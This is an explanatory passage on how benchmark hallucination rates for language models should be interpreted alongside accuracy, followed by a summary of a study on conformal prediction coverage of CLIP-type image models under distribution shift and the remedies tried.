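The current version has 3,000 questions. On it, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59 percent and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 55 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

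These hallucination rates measure how readily a model abstains when it would otherwise be wrong, not its calibration error. Suppose one model answers all of 1,000 questions, gets 600 right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Its hallucination rate is 100 percent and its ECE is zero. Another model answers 610 of the same questions, gets 600 right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.5. Its hallucination rate is 2.5 percent, but its ECE on answered questions is 0.48.

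The rate is also hard to interpret without accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 percent, in MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The company also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67.

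The published figures are enough to calculate how many wrong answers four of the models gave. The entries marked "about" and the last two columns are calculated from rounded numbers, and the last column excludes partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |
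| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because there are fewer questions it can't answer. Its hallucination rate is about five times Gemini 4 Carbon's, but which of the two is more useful depends on how much a mistake matters. If a right answer earns 1 point, Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher until the penalty for a wrong answer reaches nearly 3 points. Claude Fable 5.2 answered roughly 91 percent of the questions and Gemini 4 Carbon roughly 63 percent. The table can't show how Claude Fable 5.2 would do if it answered only the 63 percent it was most confident about.

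Learning more facts can raise a model's hallucination rate, when that rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't get right. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 10 out of 50, or 20 percent. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50 percent.

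The rate also depends on the model's settings and the question set. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11 percent at high reasoning effort and 4 percent at medium. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15 percent for that model on the earlier questions. After Artificial Analysis revised the test and removed questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4 percent, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51 to 50 percent. Rates from different versions of the test are therefore not comparable.

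Comparing successive releases on the same test can still reveal a change in behaviour. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51 percent, down from 92 percent for its predecessor, with only a modest gain in accuracy. OpenAI had evidently made the model more likely to abstain, but the test can't show whether it did so by changing the reward, the training examples or something else. The rate rose to 59 percent in GPT-6.2 Astra, which could mean that the model guesses more, or that it correctly answers questions its predecessor declined to answer.

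It is not always clear which model produced an answer. Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 with a "default fallback", which suggests that another model may have handled some of the questions.

Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in its overall ranking of models. Accuracy on the test counts for 10 percent of the ranking and avoiding hallucination for a separate 5 percent, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This gives developers some incentive to build models that abstain, which right-or-wrong grading does not.

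### Conformal thresholds on new kinds of images

A threshold that works on the calibration set can fail after release if users' inputs differ from that set. Conformal guarantees require exchangeability, which a change in the data breaks. The selector trained on TriviaQA also did badly on NQ-Open. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) measured how much such changes hurt three families of CLIP-type models.

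The table shows conformal coverage with APS. The thresholds were set on 25,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a coverage target of 90 percent, and then applied unchanged to other collections of images. For the last two collections, the thresholds were set on photographs from the same 200 classes.

| Test images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
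| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 90.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs selected to fool classifiers) | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

LAC held up less well, with coverage of 77 to 84 percent on the sketches and 29 to 45 percent on ImageNet-A.

SigLIP scores each label independently, so its scores don't add up to 1 and APS can't use their running total as a probability. Sharma and Dutta therefore applied softmax to the scores, which reduced the average set for a sketch from 940 of the 1,000 labels to about nine.

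Overall coverage on the sketches was 86 percent, close to the target, but it varied widely across classes. In the worst class, the prediction sets almost never contained the right label. Between 10 and 12 percent of classes had coverage below 70 percent. If every class had a true coverage of 90 percent, almost none would fall that low by chance with 50 sketches per class.

Sharma and Dutta also report that 41 to 44 percent of classes had coverage below 90 percent, which is much weaker evidence. Even if every class had true coverage of exactly 90 percent, sampling error alone would put about 38 percent below that level.

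The new images made an existing weakness worse. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the worst class already had coverage of only about 20 percent.

Coverage failed mostly on sketches the models could not recognize. Prediction sets contained the right label 97 to 99 percent of the time when the model's top label was right, but only 65 to 75 percent of the time when it was wrong. A class's coverage on sketches correlated strongly (about 0.7) with the model's accuracy on sketches of that class, but only weakly (0.06 to 0.19) with its accuracy, confidence or coverage on photographs of the same class. The original calibration data was therefore of little use for predicting which classes would fail.

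### Attempted remedies

Sharma and Dutta tried several ways to restore coverage. The table gives the results for CLIP on the sketches.

| Method | Data needed from the new images | Overall coverage | Coverage of worst class | Average set size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One threshold from photographs | None | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| A threshold for each class, from photographs | None | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
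| A threshold for each group of similar classes | None | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | Unlabelled sketches | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| A threshold for each class, from sketches | Labelled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Separate thresholds for each class raised coverage for the worst class on photographs from about 20 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. These thresholds did not carry over to sketches, because about 55 percent of the classes needed a looser threshold there. Conf-OT uses a batch of unlabelled images to bring the mix of predicted classes closer to the mix in the calibration set. It nearly restored overall coverage but did not improve coverage for the worst class.

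Only labelled sketches helped the worst class, and many were needed. With 15 per class, or 15,000 in all, coverage for the worst class reached about 53 percent. With five or fewer per class, the method had to return every label, because a 90 percent target needs at least nine calibration examples per class. Using the model's own predictions as labels reduced overall coverage to between 61 and 71 percent, because those predictions were wrong for exactly the classes that needed correcting.

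Raising the coverage target was not a practical solution either. With a target of 99.9 percent, coverage for CLIP's worst class was only 31 percent, and the average set contained 453 labels. Larger models recognized more sketches but left about the same share of classes, 10 to 13 percent, with coverage below 70 percent. The most accurate model tested identified 72.8 percent of the sketches correctly, but 11 percent of its classes still had coverage below 70 percent.

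Calibrating on harder images than the system will process did protect overall coverage. Thresholds set on sketches gave 91 to 92 percent coverage on the new photographs in ImageNet-V2, while thresholds set on those photographs gave only about 88 percent on sketches. This method requires labelled examples of the harder images, and it did not fix coverage for the worst classes.

Abstention also brought overall coverage close to the target, without using labels for the sketches. When the system withheld every prediction set with more than five labels, it kept 47 to 74 percent of the sketches, depending on the model, and coverage on those was 88 to 90 percent. This coverage is not guaranteed, because the system uses its own output to choose which images to keep. Abstention also leaves the hardest images without an answer, and users may still have to choose among up to five labels for the others.

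Sharma and Dutta measured coverage and set size, not ECE or harm to users. They used images from standard recognition benchmarks, not from medicine, satellites or self-driving cars, so the failure could be much larger or smaller in those settings.
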